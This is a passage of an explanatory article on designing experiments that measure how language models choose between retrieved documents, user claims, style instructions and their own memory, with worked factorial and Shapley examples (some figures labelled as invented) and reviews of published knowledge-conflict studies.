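Differences in the wrong answers and their positions could explain why the model seemed to rely on passages about twice as much as on users. The passages and users gave different wrong answers, and the passages' answers may have been more plausible. None of the six conditions that He and colleagues ran for each question swaps these answers. The passage also always came before the question and the user's claim after it.

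Swapping the answers separates plausibility from reliance on the source. The shares below are invented:

| Assignment | Document | User | Model answers 1934 | Model answers 1937 | Model answers 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1934 | 1937 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Swapped | 1937 | 1934 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

In the original assignment, the document leads the user by 50 points. After the swap, it trails by 10. The average lead, 20 points, is the document's advantage as a source. The year 1934 leads 1937 by 50 points in one assignment and 10 in the other, so the year's own advantage is 30 points on average. A tester who ran only the original assignment would have credited the document with all 50 points, when 30 of them came from the year.

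One year might do better because the model's training text contained 1934 as well as 1931, or because the model is more likely to answer with a year closer to the one in memory. Using 1928 and 1934, both three years from 1931, would remove the difference in distance, but 1934 might still have been in the training text, so the swap is still necessary. Across many questions, the tester can choose at random which source gets which wrong answer, and the differences in plausibility should average out. (An experiment on user pressure, described later, swaps the answers of a source and a user.) The tester can't swap memory's answer, since 1931 is in the model's weights.

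Giving each source a different answer shows which one the model follows when they conflict. Testing what happens when two sources agree, as in the original bridge case, requires a different design.

### Running every combination

A factorial design tests every combination of the factors. A document D, a style instruction S and a user's remark U, each present or absent, give eight prompts. Suppose the document and the user both give 1934, the style instruction asks for one confident sentence, and the tester records how often the model answers 1934. The figures are again invented.

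| Present in the prompt | Runs answering 1934 |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| D | 80% |
| S | 5% |
| U | 40% |
| D and S | 90% |
| D and U | 85% |
| S and U | 60% |
| D, S and U | 95% |

The most common kind of ablation starts from the full prompt and removes one part at a time. These leave-one-out effects are:

- **Document:** 95 − 60 = 35 points
- **Style:** 95 − 85 = 10 points
- **User:** 95 − 90 = 5 points

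Adding a single part to the bare question gives an effect of 75 points for the document, 0 for the style instruction and 35 for the user's remark. The user's remark therefore has the smallest effect by the first method and a large one by the second, even though the model and question are the same.

This happens because the remark's effect depends on what else is in the prompt. The remark adds 35 percentage points to the bare question and 55 when only the style instruction is present (from 5% to 60%). When the document is present, it adds 5, with or without the style instruction. The model already answers 1934 in 80% or 90% of runs with the document, so a second source for the same year makes little difference. Leave-one-out testing measures the remark's effect only with the document present, so it shows only the 5-point increase.

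A designer needs the 5 to predict what would happen if users stopped making such remarks and nothing else changed, and the 35 or the 55 to find out whether an insistent user could mislead the assistant when retrieval fails.

The factorial main effect averages all four comparisons for each factor:

- **Document:** (75 + 85 + 45 + 35) ÷ 4 = 60 points
- **Style:** (0 + 10 + 20 + 10) ÷ 4 = 10 points
- **User:** (35 + 55 + 5 + 5) ÷ 4 = 25 points

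Within each bracket, the first comparison uses the bare question and the last uses the prompt with both other factors. The main effect describes a setting in which each of the other factors is present half the time, which may not match how people use the assistant.

The statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates developed factorial designs for farm experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) review the arguments for them in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. Fisher argued that factorial designs are efficient, that they reveal interactions, and that a conclusion is more general if it comes from varied conditions. To illustrate the efficiency, suppose a tester has 800 runs. Leave-one-out testing divides them equally among four prompts, and each comparison uses two prompts, or 400 runs. A factorial design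 uses all 800 runs to estimate each main effect, which halves the variance of each estimate if answers are equally variable in every prompt.

Jerzy Neyman objected in 1935 that experimenters usually want a factor's effect in one particular setting. If the factors interact, the main effect can be quite different from that, and a small experiment may fail to detect the interaction. Walwyn and colleagues give an example from a trial of text messages for smokers. Among smokers who received neither of two kinds of message, 41% reported that they had stopped smoking. The figure was 43% with either kind alone and 31% with both. Each kind therefore raised the figure by 2 points alone and lowered it by 12 when added to the other. The main effect is the average of these two effects, −5 points, and matches neither. Yates replied to Neyman that only a factorial experiment could reveal such an interaction.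 A tester can address both points by publishing the share for every combination next to the averages.

### Dividing the effect with Shapley values

The full prompt produces 1934 in 95% of runs and the bare question in 5%, so the three parts together account for 90 points. The leave-one-out effects sum to 50, the effects of adding each part alone sum to 110, and the main effects sum to 95. Shapley values, which come from game theory, always sum to the total, here 90. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the rate when that part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts one by one.

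| Order of adding | D adds | S adds | U adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, S, U | 75 | 10 | 5 |
| D, U, S | 75 | 10 | 5 |
| S, D, U | 85 | 0 | 5 |
| S, U, D | 35 | 0 | 55 |
| U, D, S | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| U, S, D | 35 | 20 | 35 |
| **Average** | **58.3** | **8.3** | **23.3** |

Every row sums to 90, so the averages do as well, apart from rounding.

The Shapley values are close to the main effects because both average the same four comparisons for each factor, though with different weights. Main effects weight the four equally. In the Shapley calculation, a factor comes first in two of the six orders and last in another two, so those two comparisons get a weight of one third each, and the two in between get one sixth each. Valencia-Clavijo used the equally weighted version, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. It is the same as the factorial main effect when each factor is either present or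 absent.

Shapley values and main effects are both averages, so they hide how factors combine. Suppose there are only two factors, the page and the remark, and a bare question never produces 1934. In one model, either factor alone produces 1934 in 90% of runs, and both together do no better. In another model, neither factor alone ever produces 1934, but both together produce it in 90% of runs. In both models, each factor has a Shapley value and a main effect of 45 percentage points. But deleting the page from a prompt that contains both factors has no effect in the first model and eliminates the answer 1934 in the second.

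### Backups and overdetermination

The first of those two models is a case of overdetermination, which a tester can't detect by removing one part at a time. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that, for the same reason, researchers who switch off parts of a neural network one at a time will systematically miss causes.

In the eight-prompt example, overdetermination is a matter of degree. The page alone produces 1934 in 80% of runs and the remark alone in 40%, so the remark is only a partial backup. Removing the page from the full prompt lowers the rate of 1934 answers by 35 percentage points, and removing the remark lowers it by 5. Removing both reveals the backup, because the rate then falls by 90 points, to 5%. If the two had acted independently, it would have fallen by 40.

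Statisticians call this an interaction, the amount by which one factor's effect changes when another is present. Without the style instruction, the page adds 75 points when the remark is absent and 45 when it is present, so the interaction is −30. With the style instruction, the figures are 85 and 35, and the interaction is −50. (Yates's definition halves these numbers so that an interaction has the same standard error as a main effect.) A negative interaction between two sources of the same answer suggests that either can supply it when the other is absent.

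Averaging can also hide interactions. The style instruction increases the page's effect by 10 points when the remark is absent and reduces it by 10 when the remark is present. The interaction between page and style therefore averages zero, even though style changes the page's effect in both cases. The change from +10 to −10 is a three-way interaction of −20 points between page, style and remark.

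Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes more runs. With 100 runs for each of the eight prompts, the standard error of a main effect in this example is 2.5 points. It is 5 points for the average interaction between two factors and 10 for the three-way interaction, so chance could just barely explain the −20. The user's leave-one-out effect uses only two of the eight prompts and has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the tester couldn't confidently distinguish its 5 points from zero.

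Testing every combination doubles the number of prompts with each added factor, from eight with three factors to 1,024 with ten. This soon becomes impractical when each retrieved passage is a separate factor. A smaller test removes each factor on its own and each pair of factors. For ten factors, this takes 55 prompts besides the full one, but it misses cases where any one of three factors is enough to produce the answer. A fractional factorial design runs a chosen subset of the combinations. Walwyn and colleagues describe a trial that used 32 of the 64 possible combinations to test six changes to a report. With only half the combinations, the researchers couldn't tell some interactions apart.

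### Interactions depend on the scale

Whether two factors interact can depend on the unit of measurement. The odds of an answer are the share of runs that give it divided by the share that don't, so a share of 80% gives odds of 4 and a share of 90% gives odds of 9. The table shows the effect of the style instruction on both the share and the odds.

| Already in the prompt | Without style | With style | Points added | Odds multiplied by |
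|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Document | 80% | 90% | 10 | 2.25 |
| User's remark | 40% | 60% | 20 | 2.25 |
| Both | 85% | 95% | 10 | 3.35 |

The instruction helps the user's remark twice as much as it helps the document when measured in percentage points, but it helps them equally when measured in odds, which rise from 4 to 9 for the document and from 0.67 to 1.5 for the remark. Depending on the scale, a tester could accurately report that confident style favours the user over the document or that it favours neither.

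Percentage points show how many people will receive the answer 1934, but odds are more useful for checking whether the instruction acts the same way on both sources, because percentages have a ceiling. A source that already produces 1934 in 80% of runs can gain at most 20 points. The ceiling can also force an interaction. Adding the separate effects of the three parts would predict 1934 in 115% of runs, so their combined effect must be smaller than that sum.

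The interaction between document and user, however, appears on both scales. The remark multiplies the odds of 1934 by about 12.7 when added to the bare question but by only 1.4 when added to the document. An interaction that appears on both scales is stronger evidence that one source makes the other redundant. Testers should choose the scale before they see the results so that they can't pick whichever one shows an interaction.

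### What published factorial experiments found

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested three kinds of instruction on 164 Python problems. They varied the output format (free, JSON or XML), the persona (none, a generic developer or a senior expert) and the urgency (none, moderate or extreme), which makes 27 prompts. They ran each prompt once per problem on five OpenAI models, for 22,140 runs, and calculated:

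interaction = actual score − (baseline + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect)

Each of the three effects is measured with one instruction alone, so the difference between the actual and predicted scores combines all the pairwise and three-way interactions in one number. For GPT-4o-mini with JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency, the predicted score was 85.4%, but the actual score was 73.2%. Across the eight combinations of three instructions, GPT-4o-mini scored an average of 7.6 points lower than predicted and GPT-4o 4.2 points lower, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 scored 1.7 and 1.3 points higher.

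These numbers depend heavily on the baseline. Each separate effect is a score minus the baseline, so the prediction is the sum of the three single-instruction scores minus twice the baseline. If the baseline is low by chance, all eight predictions are too high and all eight combinations seem to fall short. GPT-4o-mini's baseline of 73.8% was near the bottom of its range (70.1% to 84.8%) and came from one run per problem. Jadhav and colleagues report a significant difference between two GPT-4o-mini prompts, but they compared the best single instruction with the worst combination, which exaggerates the gap. They left the reasoning model o3-mini out of the interaction analysis because its separate effects, at 20 to 30 points each, were limited by the maximum possible score.

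Liu ran all 32 combinations of five blocks of agent instructions: planning, tool use, note-keeping, structured reasoning and reflection. For Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, the Shapley values were 0.177 for tool use, 0.028 for structured reasoning, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for note-keeping and −0.029 for planning. Apart from rounding, they sum to the difference between the score with all five blocks (0.210) and the score with none (0.047). Only the tool-use block explained how to submit an answer, so some of its value comes from that explanation rather than from tool use.

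Liu then predicted the 32 scores with a model that added up the five effects, which explained 92% of the variation. Adding terms for every pair raised this to 94%, but made worse predictions for combinations left out of the fit (75% against 87%). So the separate effects predicted the scores well overall, even though some blocks seemed to help in one combination and hurt in another. For example, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tool use alone, but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also present. These reversals come from a single sweep and may be partly noise. When Liu repeated the comparison with tool use alone using ten random seeds, the drop shrank from 0.068 to 0.018 and was no longer significant.

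The effects also depended on the model. In single sweeps, adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score by 0.072 and raised the 70-billion-parameter version's by the same amount.

The largest design, by Lauziere and colleagues, used 8,192 prompts for the sum 3 + 2. Each prompt had one of seven instructions or none, and included or omitted each of ten worked examples, five right and five wrong. The score was the probability that the reply began with "5", divided by the same probability when the prompt contained only the sum. Adding up the separate effects of the instructions and examples explained 72% of the variation in the score for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Wrong examples lowered the score in both models, but two wrong examples together usually lowered it by less than the sum of their separate effects. This was true of 11 of the 14 such pairs selected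 for the Mistral analysis and 7 of the 9 for GPT-OSS.

The instruction "Pretend you're a math expert", which is close to a style instruction, barely affected Mistral but greatly lowered GPT-OSS's score. The lower score may not mean more wrong answers, because it depended only on the first token, and a model that began with "The answer is" would score badly even if it then answered correctly. Lauziere and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which correlated with the separate effects at 0.969 for Mistral and 0.997 for GPT-OSS. This is a weak check on the method, since both measures summarise the same comparisons.

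Valencia-Clavijo tested whether an arbitrary number in the prompt influences a model's estimate, using all 16 combinations of four prompt fields in six small models. A higher number usually raised the estimate. But in GPT-Neo-125M the number's Banzhaf value often fell when the estimate rose. This can happen because the Banzhaf value was an average over the log-probabilities of all 101 possible answers, and that average can fall while the estimate rises. A field's contribution therefore depends on which outcome is measured, and for the bridge question that should be the probability of 1934.

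Other experiments test combinations of some of the influences on a RAG answer. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) combines four instructions about how to assess a study, from a request for honesty to a demand for extreme scepticism, with four kinds of statistical results, and runs each combination 30 times. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) combines two opposing contexts with three strengths of user pressure, in which the user claims to be a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. It does not swap the user's opinion for a different one.

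None of these experiments crosses all four influences, and possibly no published experiment does. He et al. come closest. They vary the document and user pressure separately and together, and record when the model keeps its original answer, but they don't vary style. A complete design would add style as a factor and run the same eight prompts on facts the model knows well and facts it doesn't. Any apparent effect of memory could still come from other differences between the two sets of facts.

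## Testing the retrieved document against the model's memory

To test whether a model follows a document or its own memory, researchers usually take four steps:

1. Ask the question several times without documents, and keep it if the model usually gives the same answer, such as 1931.
2. Write or edit a document so that it supports another answer, such as 1934.
3. Ask the question again in a new conversation, with the document in the input.
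4. Label each reply as the document's answer, memory's answer, both or neither.

Two extra runs make the result easier to interpret. One uses the same page with 1931 on it, to check whether the model can find a date on such a page. The other uses a control edit.

Researchers have made different choices about when to count an answer as part of the model's memory, how to write the conflicting document and what the prompt should say about sources, and they have reported very different results.

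### Why the early studies disagreed

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used a program to edit existing passages. It found questions whose answers were people, dates, numbers, organisations or places, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a different answer of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

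They measured reliance on memory with the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = memory's answers ÷ (memory's answers + document's answers)

Their main model was T5, a text-generating model they trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. After training on Natural Questions, it usually gave the document's new answer no more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Many of the other replies gave a third answer. Larger versions of T5 relied more on memory. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion.

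Much of this memory came from the question-answering training itself. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear there. The 1.5% is hard to interpret because Longpre and colleagues ran no closed-book test. They counted an answer as part of the model's memory if the model gave it when shown the original passage, so the model may not have memorized many of the answers.

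Models also relied on memory more when they had trained on poorly matched passages, presumably because a model can't learn to take answers from passages that don't contain them. Training on passages that always contained the answer reduced the ratio.

One of their edits works as a control because it replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", so nothing conflicted with memory. T5 still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time. Some of these were correct answers that the strict scoring rejected, but others were errors caused by the harmless edit. So the third answers in the main test can't all be due to the conflict.

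Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that language models were highly receptive to documents that contradicted their own answers. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They first asked each model for an answer and a short explanation, without giving it any documents. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a realistic passage from scratch as evidence for it. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer.

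The researchers also checked that each model's remembered answers were stable, by giving the model its own explanation as evidence and asking again. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, between 2% and 17% of answers changed, and the researchers dropped those questions. They kept questions that a model had answered wrongly, since a wrong memory can also conflict with a document. Between 3,787 and 9,544 of PopQA's 14,267 questions remained, depending on the model.

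In the final test, each model chose between memory's answer, the document's answer and "uncertain". With two conflicting passages and no others, the memorisation ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4, 15.8% for PaLM 2 and under 5% for the five open models. It was less uniform on a set of true-or-false questions that needed several steps of reasoning, where it ranged from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B. (Adding a passage that supported memory's answer made the models much more likely to keep it, a kind of conflict that the next section covers.)

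Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on passages with swapped names. ChatGPT kept answering "Washington D.C." when the evidence read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". The commercial models were especially likely to keep their original answers, and larger open models did so more than smaller ones. Newer models can't fully explain the disagreement with the 2021 study, because the same models resisted the passages with swapped names but accepted the other kind.

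They attribute this to coherence. A passage with one name swapped still contains details that fit the original answer, like the Washington Monument, while a passage written from scratch does not. This is plausible, but the two kinds of passage differ in other ways too. ChatGPT's passage claiming that Néma is the capital of France repeats the claim, cites a government website and states that there is "no doubt". The two methods also use different rules for choosing the wrong answer. To isolate coherence, a tester would have to use the same wrong answer in both passages and assert it equally often.

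A model may also keep its answer because the test case is flawed. Of 50 reviewed cases in which models had stuck to memory, 34 had ambiguous evidence, evidence that contradicted common sense (such as a passage arguing that snow is black), or a question that gave away the answer (such as which sport EuroBasket 1953 involved).

### Confidence in memory and plausibility of the document

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how a model's confidence and how wrong the document is affect whether the model answers from the document or from memory. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They then made several versions of each document by multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifting years, and replacing names with similar, invented or comical ones.

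The table covers cases where the model's memory was right and the document was wrong. The last column applies the formula from the 2021 study to the other three columns.

| Model | Gave document's answer | Gave memory's answer | Neither | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 44% |
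| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 27% |

Llama-3 gave the document's answer less often than GPT-4o but also has a lower memorisation ratio, because the ratio excludes "neither" replies. The two measures therefore rank the two models differently on how much they rely on the document.

These rates also depend on how many of the wrong values were absurd. Without a document, GPT-4o answered that Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a congressional committee in 1975, one year before the true date. It answered 1965 when the passage gave 1965, but 1975 when the passage gave 1899 or 2053. When the passage gave 1987, it answered 1977, which matched neither the passage nor its earlier answer. A test set with fewer absurd values would probably have produced a higher rate than 60.8%. For the bridge, a tester should try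 several years, some close to 1931 and some far from it.

Similarly, the three models that provided probabilities followed the document less often when they had given their closed-book answer a higher probability. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 across the subjects, so the rate of following the document was 6 to 27 percentage points lower at a probability of 0.8 than at 0.2.

When the document was right and memory wrong, the models gave the document's answer in 79% to 90% of cases. They may not have recognised that the document was correct, because a correct dose is usually more plausible than one ten times too large, and models tend to be less confident about the questions they get wrong. Either difference would lead them to favour correct documents even if they had no other way of telling which source was right.

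Wu and colleagues used the model's confidence to choose between its closed-book answer and the answer it gave with the document. Because the two kinds of answer had different spreads of probabilities, they ranked each answer's probability against others of the same kind and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, though it also rejected more correct documents.

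The researchers measured confidence but did not assign it, so other differences between the questions, such as whether the fact changes over time, may explain part of its effect. Augenstein describes experiments in which models were harder to persuade about facts that change or are in dispute than about fixed ones. Whether a fact was fixed predicted resistance more consistently than its popularity did. Designers would want the reverse, since changing facts are a main reason to retrieve documents.

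### Answering before the document arrives

A user may ask the bridge assistant for the date, get 1931, and only then paste in the history page. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that this case differs from one where the model sees the document before answering, and that earlier studies seemed to disagree partly because they mixed the two. In this account, the document's quality matters most when it is the only source in the input, while the strength of the model's memory matters most once the model has stated its own answer. An instruction about which source to use can override both.

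The experiment tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, divided into three equal groups by Wikipedia page views. The conflicting document was one sentence that named, for example, the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the model saw only this sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the question and the model's own closed-book answer, and the user then presented the sentence and asked again.

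| Model | Correct without document | Followed document alone | Followed after answering | After answering, least-viewed third | After answering, most-viewed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
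| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When given the document alone, every model except Llama 4 Maverick almost always followed it. Even for well-known subjects, those in the most-viewed third, Claude and GPT-5.5 each followed it 98.7% of the time. The document was a single sentence with no supporting detail, so these models did not need a long, persuasive passage. This fits the coherence explanation in one respect, because a lone sentence contains nothing that points back to the original answer.

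The drop in the next column is harder to explain, because Jeripity Venkata changed two things at once. When the user presented the document after the model had answered, the message began "New source disagrees." That sentence was missing when the document came alone. The figures for GPT-5.5 show which combinations are missing:

| | Without "New source disagrees" | With "New source disagrees" |
|---|---|---|
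| No earlier answer in the conversation | 98.4% | Not tested |
| Model's earlier answer in the conversation | Not tested | 84.0% |

The 14-point drop could come from the earlier answer, the added sentence, or both. The direction of the sentence's effect is unclear, because announcing a conflict might make a model warier, while calling the source new might make it more willing to change its answer.

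A third condition nearly fills one gap. A single message quoted the model's answer back to it ("You said ...") and then gave the document, without the added sentence. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the model's memory competes with the document only if the model gave the answer in its own turn. But the difference between 98.2% and 84.0% could equally be due to the words "New source disagrees". Running the two missing combinations would show which explanation is right.

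The drop also doesn't always mean that the model kept its answer. Once it had answered, DeepSeek V3 gave neither that answer nor the document's in 25.5% of cases, and stuck to memory in about 21%. Hedging or third answers may therefore account for more than half of its fall from 96.0% to 53.4%.

The subject's popularity had little effect on whether models followed a document presented alone, except with Llama, but it had a large effect when the model had already answered. Answering first reduced how often Claude followed the document by about 5 percentage points for the least-viewed third of subjects and 27 points for the most-viewed third. In a regression, the odds of following the document fell by 31% to 40% for each unit of log page views. If the logarithm is natural, one unit means about 2.7 times as many views, and an increase of that size would lower a 90% rate of following the document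 to between 84% and 86%. The effect was weak for Gemini, and it was no longer significant when the analysis counted hedging as a separate outcome.

This experiment also wasn't limited to questions the models could answer from memory. Without a document, they were right on only 40% to 62% of the questions, so many of the "conflicts" were between a document and a guess. Models probably guess more often about obscure subjects, and a guess is easier to override. Jeripity Venkata reported results separately for right and wrong first answers only in the single-message condition. Llama followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right, while GPT-5.5's two rates were almost identical. Splitting the two-turn results the same way would show how much of the popularity effect comes from whether the model knew the answer.

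Some of the wrong answers were also implausible. One sentence named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Jeripity Venkata also tested whether facts changing over time made a difference, by counting edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found no effect. This doesn't contradict the result Augenstein describes, because PopQA's questions are mostly about things that don't change, such as who directed a film, and the edits could be to any part of the entry.

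### Documents that cost the model an answer it had

A document can also make a model lose a correct answer without offering it a false one. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) found this in models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Pandey first sorted questions by whether each model answered them correctly without documents. The models then answered again, once with passages from an ordinary search and once with a passage that contained the correct answer.

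Qwen2.5-7B lost 51% of its correct answers when it received the search results and 42% when it received a passage containing the answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter version lost 64% and 57%. The smallest model lost all of its correct answers, but it had only 11. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B couldn't answer alone, it got only 14.6% right when given a passage containing the answer.

These losses probably look larger than they are because the scoring required an exact match. "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as wrong, and a passage can easily make a model wordier without making it less accurate. Counting wordy and partial answers as correct would raise the 14.6% to about 21%, and would presumably reduce the losses too.

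The known questions also started at 100% because Pandey chose them for being correct, so some of the loss may be regression to the mean. The net change in accuracy avoids this problem, since it includes every question. For Qwen2.5-7B with search results, it was:

(81.5% × 8.0) − (18.5% × 51.2) = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 percentage points

The first bracket is the gain on questions the model couldn't answer alone, and the second is the loss on those it could. When the passage contained the answer, the net gain was 4.2 points. The strict scoring still affects both figures.

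The default prompt also told the model to answer from the context. The search put a passage with the answer among its top five results for only 16.3% of questions, so a model that followed the instruction would often have nothing to answer from and would lose a known answer. This can't explain the losses when the passage did contain the answer, which were not significantly smaller in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. Pandey concludes that in the smaller models, the mere presence of a passage causes the losses. The 7-billion-parameter model kept significantly more of its known answers when a passage contained the answer than when none did.

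### Telling the model which source to use

Pandey tested whether the instruction was responsible by comparing three prompts on Qwen2.5-3B, using search results and 200 questions. The forced prompt told the model to answer from the context. The permissive prompt told it to use the context only if it helped and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge. The minimal prompt included the passages as "Reference material" with no instruction.

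| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No passages | 19.5% |
| Permissive | 12.5% |
| Forced | 12.0% |
| Minimal | 9.0% |

Permitting the model to use its own knowledge made almost no difference. The two rates, 12.5% and 12.0%, differ by one question out of 200. This suggests that obedience was not the main cause of the losses in this model. But the test was small, covered one small model and used the same strict scoring, and larger models respond to such instructions very differently.

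For 100 of the PopQA questions, Jeripity Venkata kept the conflicting sentence and changed only the instruction. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed it in 100% of the cases scored. When they were instructed to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek. The sentence with the wrong answer was in the input under both instructions, so the fact that these models almost always follow a lone document doesn't mean they had lost access to their memory.

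Besides specifying which source to use, the own-knowledge prompt included a warning that the document "may contain errors" and an instruction not to use it. Testing one prompt with only the warning and another with only the choice of source would show which of these mattered. The results could help a designer decide whether to tell an assistant to ignore its documents or to be careful with them.

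These rates also appear to leave out replies that gave neither answer. DeepSeek's rates for the three popularity groups average about 63%, but its overall rate is 70.8%, as expected if the overall figure leaves out such replies. This affects Jeripity Venkata's claim that the instruction was the most powerful variable in the study. If "neither" replies are left out in both cases, DeepSeek followed the document about 71% of the time with the own-knowledge instruction and about 72% after it had stated its own answer, so the two had about the same effect on that model. The instruction clearly had the larger effect on GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini.

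Less extreme instructions also affect how often a model follows the document. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a strict prompt that required it to keep to the context, a standard prompt that told it to use the context, and a loose prompt that also invited it to use its own judgment. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often, and the rate fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose.

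Because of this interaction, two studies with different prompts can disagree about how much confidence matters even if they use the same model and questions. Xie and colleagues, for instance, asked models to answer from the given information "and your knowledge" when all the evidence was on one side. The models still followed the document at high rates, so a strict instruction can't explain that result.

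No wording seems to work best everywhere. Augenstein reports no clear winner in a comparison of many techniques for controlling how models use context, from prompts to changes inside the model.

### Question wording, added text and post-training

Even with the instruction fixed, the wording of the question can determine the result. Fouilhé and colleagues studied this by repeating and extending a 2023 experiment by Qinan Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. Each prompt makes a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for the capital of Poland. Fouilhé's team paired 218 countries with every wrong capital they could, which produced 47,299 prompts. They then added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or who founded a company.

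Other models also had large swings, like the 95-point swing in Qwen3-14B described earlier. The study tested five wordings on each of its 31 models. Qwen3-32B answered from memory in 2.1% of cases with the plain question-and-answer form and 95.2% with the "Of course" ending. Swings reached 89.8 points in Pythia-12B and 91.5 in Qwen3-Base-8B. Only the old GPT-2 models were fairly stable, with swings of 7 to 16 points.

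"Of course" may suggest that what follows is common knowledge, or it may resemble the wording of sentences that correctly named capitals in the training data. The false statement was the same each time, so a tester who used only one wording could have published either figure as a measure of how much Qwen3-32B relies on context.

Before interpreting low rates of answering from memory, the researchers checked whether the models knew the answers. With no conflicting statement in the prompt, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named 0% of the book authors correctly. Without this baseline, these models' failure to answer from memory would have looked like complete reliance on the context. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the answers, so memory and context did compete in those cases.

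They also tested whether the models were using the statement's meaning or just repeating a city from it, by changing it to "The capital of Poland is not London". Pythia-160M still favoured the wrong capital over the right one in 97% of cases, compared with 96% for the original statement. In Pythia-12B, the rate fell from 51% to 9%. A high context-following rate in a very small model may therefore be little more than copying. The same check would be easy to add to the bridge test, with a page stating that the bridge did not open in 1934.

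Replacing the one-sentence statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the context more often, by 1 to 57 percentage points. The extra text alone could have caused this, so Fouilhé and colleagues also tested the one-sentence statement with 128 tokens about plant cells between it and the question.

In Pythia-2.8B, the irrelevant text raised the rate of following the false statement from 29% to 93%, so a fluent passage's effect on that model might come entirely from its length or spacing. In other model families, the effect of irrelevant text was inconsistent. The rate rose by 16 points in Qwen3-Base-4B, but fell by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3. Fluent passages raised the rate in those models too, so their content probably matters there. The comparison isn't exact, because the fluent passages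 covered six kinds of fact and the test with irrelevant text covered only capitals.

The position of the filler mattered as much as its presence. Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement in 41% of cases when the filler came before it and in 93% when the filler came after it. A length control for the history page should therefore go where the page would go, and a tester should try more than one position.

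Post-training, the further training that turns a basic text-predicting model into an assistant, affected models differently. It reduced answers from memory by an average of 13 percentage points in Qwen3, but raised them by 21 in the Instruct version of Ministral-3 and lowered them by 5 in its Reasoning version. On questions about book authors, the 8-billion-parameter models moved in opposite directions by about 60 points each.

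The test may not be fair to the post-trained models. All 31 models received plain text to continue, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the assistant's reply, and their written answers were limited to ten tokens. Using plain text kept the inputs identical across models, but developers had trained the assistants on a different format. The inconsistent results show that post-training has no single effect on raw prompts like these, but they don't show how it affects a deployed assistant.

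### What a preference for context can mean

How often a model answers from context rather than memory depends on the document, the question and the prompt. A single rate, or the common claim that a model "prefers" one to the other, may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do when any of these changes. Qwen3-14B never answered from memory when asked the plain question, but did so in 71% of cases when it only had to complete a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is". GPT-5.5 follows a false sentence 98% or 6% of the time, depending on the instruction.

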